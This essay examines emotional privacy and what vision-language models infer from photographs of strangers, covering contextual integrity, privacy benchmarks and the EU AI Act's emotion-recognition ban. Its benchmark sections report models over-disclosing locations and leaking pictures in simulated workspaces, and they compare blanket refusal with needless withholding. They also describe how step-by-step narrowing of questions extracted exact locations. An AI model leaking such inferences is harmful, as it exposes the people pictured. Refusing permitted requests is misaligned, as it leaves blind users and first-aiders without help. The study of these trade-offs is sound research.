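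Three imagined cases, all involving a perfectly accurate system, illustrate what the right protects. Alfred wears glasses and a watch that monitor his stress. At a dinner with friends, his phone displays "arousal spike (87%)" while a friend's spouse is speaking, and two other guests see it. Marie, a senior surgeon in the middle of a custody dispute, arrives at work wanting to keep the matter out of the hospital. A screen in front of her colleagues labels her "Not emotionally ready to proceed", and the system temporarily blocks her from signing surgical orders. A government minister apologises on television after the killing of a teenager, but viewers' phones rate her remorse at 10%, and commentators discuss the score instead of her reasons. Alfred can't present himself as he wishes, Marie can't keep her roles apart, and the minister's apology fails to calm the public or bring it together.

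Prégent argues contextual integrity handles all three cases poorly. Marie's hospital adopted the monitor through proper procedures, so the flow may already match the hospital's norms. Alfred's reading moves from self-care into friendship, where the norms are informal and an evaluator can't easily say which value should decide. In the minister's case, people disagree about the purpose of the context itself, because some want politicians to be transparent and others think public trust requires some reserve.

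The right to emotional privacy avoids these difficulties because it depends on whether a person can still influence what others read in her, whatever the local norms are. Under CI, the test is whether information moved in accordance with the legitimate norms of its context. The right to emotional privacy can be violated even if nobody looks at the data. According to Prégent, Marie has lost something as soon as the hospital's system reads her continuously, even if no supervisor ever opens the file.

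Prégent would keep CI and add the right to its moral evaluation. An evaluator would treat expressive ability as necessary to many social practices, and anyone who wanted to read people's emotions would have to justify the loss of that ability. Marie's hospital could then use a confidential check instead of a public alert, and Alfred's watch could store its readings for him to look at later. Stronger reasons can still outweigh the right.

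Consent plays a smaller part. Travellers might validly agree to emotional screening at an airport checkpoint, which is brief and involves little emotional exchange. Marie can't agree to reveal only her feelings as a surgeon, because the monitor doesn't separate them from her feelings about her divorce. She also can't consent for her colleagues, who work under the same monitor.

PYMNTS describes a stricter protection proposed by Bouchagiar, a human right to "opacity". It would keep governments out of emotional states that are unconscious or that no human could see, whatever public interest they claimed. That right would not help Alfred, because his problem comes from his own watch and his friends.

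For photographs of strangers, emotional privacy covers less than CI does. It protects information about emotions, so it doesn't directly apply to pregnancy or liver disease, though people also control how visible these are, with loose clothes or make-up. A chatbot that answers questions about single photographs also does much less than a system that reads everyone continuously. Prégent thinks emotional privacy may still apply to systems that only partly work, if they make emotions easier to read in ways that put pressure on how people express themselves.

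### The same mistake everywhere

Human observers make different mistakes. One colleague thinks a man looks depressed, while another thinks he is bored. If both consult the same model, they may get the same wrong answer. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) summarises Kleinberg and Raghavan's formal version of this worry, algorithmic monoculture, in which institutions that share a model make perfectly correlated errors. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025) reports that Bommasani and colleagues showed decisions can also converge when different algorithms share only some components. Someone who checks one app's answer with another may therefore not be getting an independent second opinion.

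Suppose five employers screen applicants' photographs for depression, with a false-alarm rate of 10%, and a man who isn't depressed applies to all five. If they use different models whose errors are independent, the chance that at least one flags him is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%, and the chance that all five do is 1 in 100,000. If they share one model that always gives him the same answer, both chances are 10%. Sharing a model therefore spares more applicants from any false alarm, but anyone it wrongly flags is flagged by every employer. Different models are better for a man who needs only one job, while a shared model is safer for someone whose reputation a single rumour could ruin.

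*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) describes the real case of Kyle Behm, whose job applications were repeatedly rejected. He eventually learned that all the firms were using the same hiring algorithm, which had seemingly detected his mental health condition and marked him down for it. Hedden and Raghavan still think critics exaggerate the danger of exclusion. When the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people go without one whether or not firms share an algorithm. A runner-up at one firm may also be the top candidate at the next, once the winner has taken a job. And a single algorithm may make discrimination easier to detect and correct.

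They concede that the result changes if each firm hires everyone whose score exceeds a fixed threshold. Health labels usually work more like this than like a ranking. Labelling one person as depressed doesn't spare anyone else the label, and a man wrongly labelled has not lost a place that somebody else gains. Their reassurance therefore applies to who gets a job, but not to what people believe about someone's health.

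Chance also affects these inferences more than a high accuracy score suggests. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) notes that equally accurate models can make conflicting predictions about the same person. If one company's model dominates, the company's choice among equally accurate versions could determine whether a particular healthy person is falsely labeled wherever the model is used.

Errors may also fall unevenly on groups. *Correlation of Rankings in Matching Markets* (2025) finds that inequality between groups may increase when decision-makers' rankings agree more closely for one group than for another. An average error rate can hide unequal treatment. In the crowd of a million, suppose the false-alarm rate is 9% for nine tenths of the passengers and 19% for the other tenth, perhaps because a medical condition makes their faces less mobile. If depression is equally common in both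 groups, the software still produces 95,000 false alarms, but the smaller group gets 18,050 of them, or 19%, a disparity that nobody could discover by examining one passenger's information flow.

Accurate inferences can also cause collective harm. Prégent holds that emotional privacy is an individual right that also protects society's interest in practices such as public apology. On this view, a station operator that infers every passenger's emotions must justify the effect on society as well as the discomfort of particular passengers. If people stopped crying on platforms because a camera might record it, others would lose the chance to notice and comfort them.

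### Old photographs and new inferences

An old photograph can reveal more about a person as models improve. Suppose a student posted holiday pictures years ago, when nobody could have learned much about her health from them. A company that kept copies can now run a new model on them to infer more, without asking her for anything.

Engelmann and Nissenbaum discuss a well-known study that seems to show how much such pictures can reveal. Reece and Danforth paid online workers, who agreed to share their Instagram pictures, to complete a standard depression questionnaire. They used the answers to classify each worker as depressed or healthy, then trained a model to find differences in colour between the two groups' pictures. They concluded that the images contained markers of depression.

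Engelmann and Nissenbaum consider this an example of "conceptual overfitting", forcing a complex concept onto easily obtained data that has little to do with it. Clinicians diagnose depression from interviews, medical history and examinations, and use questionnaires only as support. A correlation between colours and questionnaire scores is much weaker evidence. People may therefore learn something true about the student from a new model, or only gain a new reason to suspect her.

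*What's Privacy Good for?* (2025) argues that CI can't identify a violation once posting pictures or videos online has become normal, even if later technology makes the practice harmful. Its example is generative models that make fake pornography from videos people had posted earlier. The paper overstates the problem, because Nissenbaum would assess the later use as a new flow with its own norms. But the student still lacks a good moment to object. When she posted the pictures, the flow was acceptable and nobody could make the inference. The company already has the pictures by the time it can, and deleting her own copies won't remove the ones that a company such as Clearview has collected.

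KC and colleagues consider a similar question about personal data that a language model has memorised in training but not yet revealed. In their view, memorising the data already needs a legal justification, and the risk grows as people become able to extract or infer the information outside its original context. By the same reasoning, a company would need a justification for keeping the student's pictures even before any model could interpret them, and another for each new kind of inference.

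### Glances, benefits and totals

People read each other's faces constantly, and social life depends on it. The philosopher Jesper Ryberg has used a similar example of people observing each other to challenge critics of surveillance cameras. If someone who watches the street from a window violates nobody's privacy, he argues, critics must identify an inherent difference between that person and the camera.

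Prégent replies that a human observer interprets an expression within a shared situation and can ask about it or change his mind, whereas a machine delivers a diagnosis. Small improvements can also add up to a different practice, as they did when mobile phones became general-purpose computers. She admits that the point where the practice changes is almost impossible to locate, but assumes that a fully working system has passed it by definition. Her reply is therefore more convincing about a station where machines read everyone than about the man with one photograph, whose use of the machine is closer to asking an observant friend.

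Her reply also changes what "the total" means. She locates the wrong in the loss of the background opacity that expression depends on, rather than in any single exposure or the accumulation of exposures. This loss begins as soon as reliable reading is continuously available. On this view, the millionth reading may add nothing to the wrong, and reducing the number of readings would not help much if passengers still knew that the system could read them at any time.

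The technology also has benefits. Leiden University's *What would happen to human interaction if AI could read our emotions?* mentions earlier detection of neurological disorders and help for people who find emotions hard to recognise. Prégent suggests that care homes could use it to notice distress in people with dementia who can no longer say that they are in pain or afraid. It can also help a blind person by describing a frown, and if the description reports only what a sighted companion would notice, others keep as much control over their expressions as they had before.

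A low base rate does not rule out medical screening either. If a condition is dangerous and treatable, finding 40,000 people who have it may be worth 95,000 false alarms, provided there is an inexpensive second test. A second test with the same sensitivity and specificity, and with independent errors, would leave 32,000 correct alarms and 9,500 false ones, making 77% of the alarms correct. Running the same model on the same picture again would not have this effect, because the model would tend to repeat its mistakes. Healthcare can provide the second test, the treatment and the confidentiality, whereas an advertiser at a railway station has no reason to provide any of them.

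Defenders of CI can also deny that the theory has to examine one flow at a time. Nissenbaum already considers accumulated information when she contrasts ten glances into a shopper's trolley with one party's complete record. The heuristic's moral evaluation, which Shvartzshnaider and Duddu consider crucial for disruptive technologies, also covers effects on society as a whole. Engelmann and Nissenbaum admit that clever inference can still lead from appropriate flows to inappropriate ones. They propose regulating all five parameters instead of only the type of data, for example by limiting who may receive an inference and on what conditions. They would judge each limit by whether it serves the values of society and the purposes of the context. Under this test, an evaluator could count both the 95,000 false alarms and the passengers who become afraid to cry.

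However, she reaches this evaluation only if the practice breaks a norm or no norm covers it, and the theory doesn't specify how broadly to define the practice. In the cancer survivor's case, someone who evaluated only the chatbot would miss the insurer's decision. A similar problem seems to arise when a million people each ask a chatbot about one stranger, since none of them is running a surveillance system.

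But all their questions may go to the same operator, which can decide in advance how its model should respond. An evaluator can therefore treat the operator's policy as a single practice, such as telling anyone who asks whether a stranger looks depressed. The operator is then responsible for all million answers, including the errors. It can't defend its answer to the man on the platform by comparing it to a single glance, because it answers everyone else who asks under the same policy.

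## Can a vision-language model apply the test itself?

An operator that needs one policy for everyone could instruct its model to run the CI test on each request instead of applying a fixed rule, so that the first-aid volunteer gets an answer about the runner but the runner's employer does not. This would work only if the model could get enough information about the request and then acted on it.

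### What the model has to go on

A model that receives the platform photograph would have to fill in the five parameters from the picture, the man's question and perhaps a system instruction, which is text that the operator places before every conversation. The picture shows what the woman looks like, but not whether she is the man's friend, employee or customer. The only evidence about the recipient is what he types, and an employer could falsely type "I'm a first-aider". A posed smile may suggest that someone agreed to be photographed, but not that they agreed to have a chatbot analyse the picture. The model controls only the information type, because that depends on its answer.

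A photograph often shows the setting, but a setting is not a context in Nissenbaum's sense. A picture of a patient in a hospital corridor may come from a nurse, a visitor or an insurer's investigator. The picture may also leave out important facts. *Emotion Experience, Expression, and Perception* (2026) describes a social media post that a man wrote to commemorate his dead mother. Two of three readers thought it expressed joy, and one of them saw simply "a son with his mother".

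A system instruction can supply some of the missing context. The organisers of a marathon could give their medical team an app, check who has an account, and tell the model that every user is a first-aider on duty. The operator of a general chatbot can't do this because it doesn't know its users' roles.

### The nearest test: where was this photograph taken?

Yang, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language Models Respect Contextual Integrity in Location Disclosure?*, tested whether models adjust their answers to context when inferring the location of real photographs. Their benchmark, VLM-GeoPrivacy, contains 1,200 pictures selected from more than 100,000 in public collections. Most have a sensitive feature, such as a bystander, a child or a political protest.

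Human annotators answered seven questions about each picture. Six included how recognisable the place was, whether the photographer meant to show it, whether a face was visible, and whether the picture contained location clues that the photographer had probably overlooked. The seventh asked whether a model should disclose at most a broad region, the country or city, or the exact place. The guidelines called for withholding the location of political events, unlawful acts and children. On 200 pictures that two people labelled separately, Krippendorff's alpha for the seventh question was 0.83, where 1 means perfect agreement.

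Yang and colleagues then asked 14 models where each photograph was taken. An answer over-discloses if it is more specific than the annotators' label and under-discloses if it is less specific. The table gives the results for four models. For comparison, its last two rows show how two simple rules would score. Those rows use the label counts that *Steering Vision-Language Models for Visual-Contextual Privacy in Location Disclosure* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gives for 1,198 of the pictures.

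| Model or rule | Matches the label | Over-discloses | Under-discloses |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 49.7% | 38.9% | 11.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 49.3% | 11.5% | 39.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 47.5% | 45.6% | 6.9% |
| GPT-5 | 45.3% | 47.6% | 7.1% |
| Refuse every request | 40.5% | 0% | 59.5% |
| Always give the exact place | 39.5% | 60.5% | 0% |

The best of the 14 models, o3, beat always refusing by only about nine percentage points. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 had similar scores but made opposite mistakes. When the annotators wanted the location withheld, GPT-5 disclosed it 83.5% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4 disclosed it 20.4% of the time. Models released since then may do better.

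Seven of the eight proprietary models did better when they were given the seven questions as multiple choice, with a summary of the guidelines, than when they answered freely. In the multiple-choice format, GPT-5 picked the right level of disclosure for 64.7% of the pictures and Gemini 2.5 Flash for 66.6%. All six open-weight models did worse in this format. Models over-disclosed more often when a user narrowed the question step by step, asking first for the country and then for the city. Asked this way, o3 gave the exact place for 97.2% of the pictures whose photographers had not meant to show it, up from 34.7% with a single question. A user could ask about a stranger's health in the same way, starting with whether she looks unwell, then whether the trouble is her stomach, then whether she might be pregnant.

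The models were more cautious when a face was visible, but not as cautious as the annotators thought they should be. They tended to withhold too much when the pictures were harmless. GPT-5's over-disclosure fell by 24.9% when the prompt included three similar pictures with human-checked answers.

### Steering a model towards the right level

A model may contain information about the right level of disclosure that its answers don't reflect. Chen and colleagues looked for this information in four small open-weight models by reading each model's hidden state, a long list of numbers, just before it produced the first word of its answer. A linear formula applied to these numbers predicted the annotators' label for 54% to 59% of the pictures, while the models' own answers matched it for only 28% to 47%.

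Their method uses this information to change the answer. It first places a picture on a scale from "withhold" to "exact place". Then, while the model writes, it adjusts the hidden state *h*:

h′ = h + αv

Here *v* is the average difference between the hidden states behind more guarded (or more detailed) answers and those behind intermediate ones, and α sets how strongly the model is steered. Pictures in the middle of the scale get no adjustment. With steering, the share of Llama 3.2's answers that matched the label rose from 38.7% to 54.3%, and both kinds of error fell. A written privacy policy in the system instruction mostly exchanged one error for the other, cutting Llama 3.2's over-disclosure from 40.7% to 23.9% but raising its under-disclosure from 20.6% to 40.7%. Even when Chen and colleagues supplied the correct level for every picture, the steered answers matched it only 65% to 74%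 of the time.

The main drawback for CI is that the target depends only on the picture. This suits Chen and colleagues' aim of resisting users who try to extract a location with clever phrasing. But the volunteer and the employer would get the same answer about the runner.

### When a scenario states who is asking

*MPCI-Bench* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) supplies the information that the location test left out. For each of 1,026 pictures, GPT-4o wrote one scenario in which sharing the picture is proper and another in which it is not, specifying all five parameters each time. In one example, a festival participant's traditional clothes suggest a cultural affiliation. An event photographer may send the picture to a cultural archivist, but not to an employer who is screening applicants. As with the runner, the recipient would infer the sensitive information from the picture.

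Models judged these scenarios well. GPT-5 was right about 97.3% of the short versions and 93.7% of the versions expanded into a six-sentence story. Wang and Zhang then placed the models in a simulated workspace with email and messaging and told them to complete a task. When asked, GPT-5 still judged 89.7% of the cases correctly, but it leaked the picture or what it showed in 56.9% of the improper cases, and GPT-4o did so in 90.4%.

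These figures mainly measure how often the models passed pictures on. On average, 59% of the leaks consisted only of attaching the image, without stating what it implied. The stories also made the picture useful for the task, which made the models more likely to share it. The correct answers are based partly on one model's estimate of people's norms, although the majority vote of five graduate students matched the automated verdict on appropriateness in 92% of the 50 stories they checked.

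Wang and Zhang closed much of the gap between judgement and action by instructing the model to check the privacy norms before sharing. This cut Mistral Large 3's leaks from 82.1% to 29.6%, and the model still shared the picture in 92.0% of the cases where it should. A general instruction to reason step by step cut leaks further, to 8.6%, but proper sharing fell from 97.3% to 13.4%. An operator can therefore get a model to use the five parameters once the model has them, but has no reliable way to supply them for a photograph from an unknown user.

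### Tests closer to health and emotion

There appears to be no comparable benchmark for whether a model should tell a particular person that a stranger looks ill, pregnant or depressed, so the location results are only an analogy. The analogy is weakest for the middle level of disclosure. Naming the country instead of the street usually protects people, but even a vague remark like "she seems unwell" may reveal what the woman wanted to hide. People also photograph landmarks so that others will recognise them, but few people pose to display an illness. A guess about grief is also harder to verify than a location, which can be checked on a map.

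Some other tests are closer in subject but leave out more of the theory. *SituationalPriv* pairs each of 440 pictures with two uses that change what counts as private in it. The pictures come from the DIPA2 collection, whose categories omit medical information, according to *Assessing Visual Privacy Risks in Multimodal AI* (Tsaprazlis, Feng and colleagues, 2025).

Tsaprazlis and colleagues' taxonomy includes a health category, which covers medical records, prescriptions, health devices and visible disabilities. They tested whether five small open-weight models could recognise this content. The best of them, Llama 3.2, found 48% of the pictures with health information, and 58% of the pictures it flagged as containing health information did contain it. A model that misses an insulin pump cannot assess whether to mention it. Larger models may notice more, but the study did not test any.

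The nearest benchmark for the body itself is PRISM, from *Safe-LLaVA* (Kim, Sirnam and colleagues, 2025). It uses 2,200 pictures to test whether models reveal people's age, gender, race, eye colour or body weight when a user asks directly or only wants a description. On PRISM, o3 refused direct questions about race and gender but answered the rest. With a similar set of questions, *PrivMark* (Xing, Akbari and colleagues, 2026) found that three open-weight models refused 2.8%, 9.0% and 53.7% of direct questions. In both benchmarks a refusal is always the right answer to a direct question, so a model could get full marks for refusing to tell a doctor that a patient looks underweight.

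Emotion benchmarks generally test whether a model reads an emotion correctly, not whether it should share the reading. *LongEmo* (2026), a benchmark on long videos, comes a little closer to the second question. It recommends that application developers preserve uncertainty and keep direct evidence separate from inferred emotion.

### Do these benchmarks test contextual integrity?

In their position paper, Shvartzshnaider and Duddu object that all nine earlier studies they reviewed used stand-ins for privacy norms, mostly laws or people's survey answers. Preferences can differ from norms, as when patients dislike having certain diseases reported to health authorities. They also object that the studies treated a context as the details of one task instead of a whole sphere of social life. They don't consider the studies worthless, but they want researchers to say that CI inspired their work,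 not that the work measures privacy as CI defines it.

Of the benchmarks above, the objection is most damaging to PRISM, Xing and colleagues' questions and the visual privacy taxonomy, which sort information by type and so test a different idea of privacy. Tsaprazlis and colleagues acknowledge this and leave CI to future work. VLM-GeoPrivacy fares better because it counts needless withholding as a mistake. But its labels come from annotators whose guidelines drew partly on privacy and human rights law, and it does not specify the recipient's role and purpose. The steering study inherits both problems. MPCI-Bench specifies all five parameters but relies on GPT-4o for the norms. None of these benchmarks has a step like the CI heuristic's moral evaluation, so a high score would show that a model reproduces certain judgements, but not that those judgements are justified.

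Shvartzshnaider and Duddu's other complaint is that a model may answer differently when the same prompt is repeated or paraphrased, or when the answer options change places, and none of the nine studies dealt with all three. Prompt wording also affects work on pictures. In Tsaprazlis and colleagues' study, one model called nearly every picture safe until the prompt listed the categories of private information, after which it called nearly every picture private. The language of the prompt matters too. On Sun and colleagues' health tasks, Phi-3.5-vision refused 39% of the requests in English and 0.2% in Chinese.

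Their own remedy is a measure called privacy bias. As Shvartzshnaider and Duddu (2026), in *Privacy Bias in Language Models*, define it, a model's privacy bias is how appropriate its answers rate an information flow. The "privacy bias delta" is the gap between that rating and the expected one:

Δ = average distance between A (the model's rating) and T (the expected rating)

Suppose a model rates "a chatbot tells an employer that a runner may have heat illness" at 4 on a scale from 1 (unacceptable) to 5 (acceptable), but the rating under the norm is 1. The delta for this flow is the difference, 3.

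In *Investigating Privacy Bias in Training Data of Language Models*, Shvartzshnaider and Duddu (2024) gave open-weight models each scenario in eleven wordings and three orders of the answer options, to keep wording from distorting the ratings. They kept only the scenarios on which a majority of the 33 answers agreed. Under a similar procedure, GPT-4o mini consistently gave unfavorable ratings to sharing data for advertising or storing it indefinitely in scenarios about fitness trackers and home assistants.

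An operator could use the same method before release to check what its model rates as proper. But the scenarios so far are text, and the method discards cases where the model's answers are unstable, which may well include the curious stranger. The measure also needs a value for T, which Shvartzshnaider and Duddu took from survey answers in one of their tests. They criticise this kind of stand-in, but acknowledge that identifying real norms remains an open problem. Finally, the ratings are judgements, and Wang and Zhang's results show that good judgements may do little to improve a model's conduct.

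### Four ways to respond

No matter what the operator can measure, it has to choose how its model will respond. The table compares the drawbacks of four policies for a blind user who wants to know what a picture shows, a friend worried about the person in it, and that person.

| Policy | Blind user | Worried friend | Person pictured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse always | Learns less than sighted people see | Gets no help, even in an emergency | Avoids the model's guesses, but may go without help |
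| Describe without inferring | Has to interpret the details alone | Learns the visible signs, but not what they may mean | Loses little beyond what the picture already shows |
| Ask for the purpose | Must justify a request that sighted people never need to make | Loses a little time | Has protection only from users who tell the truth |
| Answer by context | Gets a full answer or a puzzling refusal, depending on the model's guess | The same | Is exposed whenever the model guesses wrongly in the user's favour |

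Refusal is the simplest policy to state, and models can follow it when the question is narrow. *Physiognomy Revisited* (Datta, Dutta and KhudaBukhsh, 2026) found that models from Google and OpenAI consistently declined to say whether a person in a single picture was gay or straight, but often agreed to alter a face to "look gay". OpenAI's model sometimes refused and sometimes accepted the same request, and it refused more often for some groups than others. A ban on diagnosing strangers might similarly stop a model from answering "Is she depressed?" but not "Write a short story about this woman's life".

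The location figures allow a rough estimate of when always refusing is the better choice. If each under-disclosure counts as one unit of harm, always refusing causes 59.5 units per hundred requests, while Claude Sonnet 4 causes 39.2 units plus 11.5 times the weight given to an over-disclosure. The totals are equal when that weight is (59.5 − 39.2) ÷ 11.5, or about 1.8. So if exposing a location is at least twice as bad as withholding one, a model that always refused would have done less harm than Claude Sonnet 4. For GPT-5 the threshold is only 1.1. For health, either error could be the worse one, since a needless refusal might only prevent a joke about a stranger, or it might delay an ambulance.

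Photographers and publishers can also alter their pictures to make models more likely to refuse. Xing and colleagues make small changes to a picture's pixels that push models towards refusing questions about the body. This raised one model's refusal rate from 2.8% to 72.7%. A newspaper could treat its marathon photographs this way, but models would then be as likely to refuse blind readers as prying employers. The woman on the platform couldn't use the method, because the man has the original picture.

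Description does the least harm to the three people overall, but models need help to do it. According to Xing and colleagues, a plain request to describe an image can produce "a young Asian woman with brown eyes", which includes a guess at her ethnicity. Kim and colleagues trained a model to avoid such guesses by replacing personal details with neutral words such as "person", but then a blind user may not learn that the person is elderly. Even an accurate description can imply a conclusion through the details it includes. If the man asks whether the woman is pregnant, replying that her hand is resting on her stomach more or less answers yes.

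Asking users for their purpose helps honest users get a suitable answer, but the model can't check what they say. Their answers may also tell the operator more about the person pictured. For example, a friend who writes "this is Maya, she's been ill since Tuesday" has told the operator her name and that she is ill, in addition to sharing her photograph.

CI recommends answering by context in principle, and this policy suits services such as the marathon app, whose operator has checked who the users are. For a general chatbot, it works only where the missing facts would not change whether an answer is acceptable. In the marathon case, "She is crying" was acceptable whoever asked, and "She may be depressed" was unacceptable for everyone except perhaps the runner herself. A warning that someone who has collapsed needs emergency help is also acceptable, because any decent bystander should act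 on it. Other answers, such as "She may have heat illness", are acceptable for the volunteer but not for the employer. In these cases the model would do best to describe what is visible and add general advice, for example that anyone who becomes confused while running in the heat needs medical help at once. The worried friend can act on that advice, and the employer learns little beyond what the newspaper had already shown him.

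## What do law and developers' rules do instead?

Laws already restrict what companies may infer about people, and AI developers have published rules of their own, so the operator of a general chatbot cannot freely choose how its model answers. Some of these rules depend on the setting and the roles of the people in it, in line with CI. Others depend on the type of data or the technology, so they apply equally to a first-aid volunteer and an employer. European law contains both kinds.

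### The European ban on inferring emotions at work and school

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, entered into force in August 2024. Its Article 5(1)(f) forbids anyone to sell or use AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed much of the Act in July 2026 but left this ban unchanged.

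*EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* gives unequal power as the main reason for singling out these two settings, because workers and students can't easily refuse. The Commission interprets "workplace" broadly, to include shops, cars, video calls and job interviews. The table pairs some of the Commission's examples, and the two in each pair often involve the same technology.

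| Banned | Not banned by this article | What differs in CI terms |
|---|---|---|
| A call centre tracks its employees' anger | A call centre tracks its customers' anger | Subject |
| Managers receive the results | Employees use the software only for their own training, and the personnel department never sees the results | Recipient |
| A school requires students to use a language app that reads emotions | Someone uses the app outside any school | Context |
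| An employer measures employees' anxiety | An employer measures dangerous stress in people who handle hazardous chemicals | Purpose |

An evaluator using contextual integrity would recognise this way of drawing distinctions, including its attention to purpose, which several researchers want to add to the framework's five parameters.

The Commission interprets the exceptions narrowly. Therapeutic uses must involve approved medical devices, and software that detects burnout or depression among employees does not qualify. The safety exception covers protecting life and health but not preventing theft. An employer who relies on an exception may infer no more than is strictly necessary and may not reuse the data, for example to judge someone's performance. The Commission does accept a medical use for software that makes workplaces more accessible to blind or autistic employees, and mentions that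 it could help them understand colleagues' emotions. Such help goes beyond the plain description that CI supported for the blind reader of the marathon story.

Outside work and education, the Act permits emotion recognition but classes it as high-risk. Providers of high-risk systems will have to manage risks, document how the system works and make human oversight possible. These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Systems already on the market by then will generally be exempt until their design changes significantly.

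The EU's AI Act already requires deployers to inform people exposed to an emotion recognition system that it is operating, with an exception for some uses against crime (European Commission, *Article 50*). A deployer is a person or organisation that uses an AI system other than for personal, non-professional purposes. According to the Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, the duty applies from 2 August 2026 and covers later analysis of recordings as well as live analysis. Deployers need not disclose the system's purpose. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

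A railway company that read every passenger's emotions would therefore have to put up a notice, but the ban would not stop it. CI is stricter, because a notice does not make an information flow appropriate, and passengers who need to get to work can hardly choose another station.

### Feelings, physical states and visible expressions

The European Commission's *Article 3*, which reproduces the Act's definitions, defines an emotion recognition system as one intended to identify or infer people's emotions or intentions from their biometric data. Biometric data is personal data resulting from specific technical processing of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics, such as facial images. The Commission applies this definition to the ban too. It counts inferences from facial expressions, posture, movement and typing rhythm, but not from the content of a text.

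This distinction is hard to apply to a VLM. If the chatbot concludes that the woman on the platform is grieving, it relies on her biometric data if it infers this from her wet cheeks, but not if it relies only on the man's caption, "she just came from a funeral". A model usually combines both kinds of evidence, and its own explanation doesn't reliably show which one mattered. The legal category of an answer could therefore depend on a fact that neither the man nor a regulator can easily establish.

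The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* points out that the meaning of "biometric data" in the AI Act is also uncertain. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, data is biometric only if it allows or confirms someone's unique identification. The Commission thinks this condition does not apply to the AI Act, but Recital 14 of the Act calls for interpreting its concept of biometric data in the light of the GDPR's. If the condition does apply, the ban might not cover software that infers a stranger's sadness but cannot identify her.

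*Recital 18* of the Act does not count physical states, such as pain and fatigue, as emotions. It also does not treat detecting readily apparent expressions, gestures and movements as emotion recognition, unless the system uses them to infer an emotion. The Commission's examples follow almost exactly the line between description and state inference, since observing that a person is smiling is not emotion recognition, but concluding that she is happy is.

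The Act also distinguishes between kinds of inferences about a person's state, which CI does not. It counts "She is frightened" as an emotion inference, but not "She is exhausted" or "She is in pain". The Commission adds that identifying whether a person is sick is not emotion recognition either. The Future of Privacy Forum objects that pain and fatigue also produce expressions that people can mistake for emotions. Depression is especially hard to classify because it is an illness, yet the Commission treats software that detects it among employees as banned.

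Health inferences may still fall under the Act's rules on biometric categorisation, which means assigning people to categories by their biometric data. One system that the European Commission's *Biometrics* lists as high-risk infers disease from patients' gait and sorts the patients by stage of illness. Estimating age or gender is not high-risk on this ground, because the GDPR does not treat those attributes as sensitive. The Act bans biometric categorisation only when it aims to infer someone's race, politics, religion or philosophy, trade union membership, sexual orientation or sex life. Health is not on that list, so the Act would let a company sell software that sorts strangers into "ill" and "well" by their faces, subject to the high-risk duties.

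### A general chatbot and a street photograph

Whether a general VLM counts as an emotion recognition system depends on its intended purpose. Under the Act, the provider sets this purpose in its instructions, advertising and technical documentation. A company that sells an all-purpose assistant might never mention emotions in these materials.

A provider's silence about high-risk uses may not be enough to keep its system from being classed as high-risk. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reads the European Commission's draft guidelines as presuming that broadly marketed, multi-purpose systems have high-risk purposes unless the provider clearly excludes those uses across all its documents. An exclusion in the terms of service alone might not suffice. *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*, by the law firm Paul, Weiss, applies the same point to the interfaces through which other companies build products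 on language models. If the final guidelines keep this presumption, providers will have a strong reason to prohibit emotion inference generally, even where the context would justify it.

The man on the platform is using the chatbot for himself, so he has no duties as a deployer and does not have to tell the woman that he asked it about her feelings.

By contrast, an employer could probably break the ban by asking a chatbot whether an employee is unhappy, even if the chatbot's provider never intended that use, because the ban covers the use of AI systems as well as their sale. The Future of Privacy Forum considers it unclear how the ban applies to systems that infer emotions only as a secondary function, such as meeting software that mainly produces transcripts. The ban also might not cover the marathon photograph, because it shows the runner on her day off. But the Forum reads Recital 44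 as extending the ban to situations related to the workplace, and these would include an employer using the answer in a decision about her job.

The same employer could ask "Is she ill?" without breaching the ban, because sickness is not an emotion. CI gives no reason to treat this question more leniently than one about emotion. If anything it is worse, because the norm that employees disclose their own illnesses is one of the firmest in the marathon case.

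### Does the ban have a loophole?

Prégent's two-page commentary, *Is there not an obvious loophole in the AI act's ban* (2025), argues that the ban on emotion recognition has a loophole. *Teaching without emotions* attributes one version of this argument to some commentators, who reason that the basis for the ban may disappear if developers fix the scientific flaws used to justify it. Recital 44 cites three such flaws in emotion recognition: limited reliability, lack of specificity and limited generalisability. Barrett and colleagues applied the same three standards to facial expressions. The commentators' worry fits Prégent's thesis that the main danger is systems that read emotions accurately.

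*Teaching without emotions* rejects this interpretation. The Act sets no level of accuracy at which emotion recognition becomes acceptable, and it treats the practice as intrinsically intrusive where power is unequal. This reading of the current text is convincing, because even a perfectly accurate system would remain illegal in an office. The critics' concern is stronger as a prediction of how the law might change. EU institutions must keep the list of banned practices under review, and a company with an accurate product could argue that half of the original justification no longer holds.

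An employer could more easily get around the ban by using the definitions, buying software that reports "fatigue" instead of "boredom", or "pain" instead of "distress". The Commission has anticipated one such change of label: it counts finding that someone has an "angry attitude" as inferring an emotion. It gives no comparable warning about physical states. If a "fatigue score" mainly tracked employees' low spirits, a regulator would have to judge the software by what it measured rather than by its label, much as Nissenbaum would with a data broker's invented categories.

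The ban may also leave out intentions, because the article mentions only emotions, while the definition of an emotion recognition system includes both. The Future of Privacy Forum gives the example of software that analyses an employee's face in meetings and detects that she plans to resign. Both the Commission and the Dutch data protection authority think the ban covers intentions, but a court would have to read that into the article.

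### Sensitive conclusions under the GDPR

The GDPR's rules depend first on the type of data. Article 9 prohibits processing special categories of personal data, including data about health, religion and sexual orientation, unless an exception applies. Emotions are not a special category. "She has depression" is therefore health data, while "She is sad" is ordinary personal data, which a company may process on less demanding grounds.

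Regulators can still protect ordinary data by considering the context. In 2022 the Hungarian data protection authority ruled against Budapest Bank, which had used AI to analyse emotions in recorded calls. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the authority did not class the voice data as biometric. It required a separate balancing of interests for employees because of their subordinate position. It also ordered the bank to stop analysing emotions.

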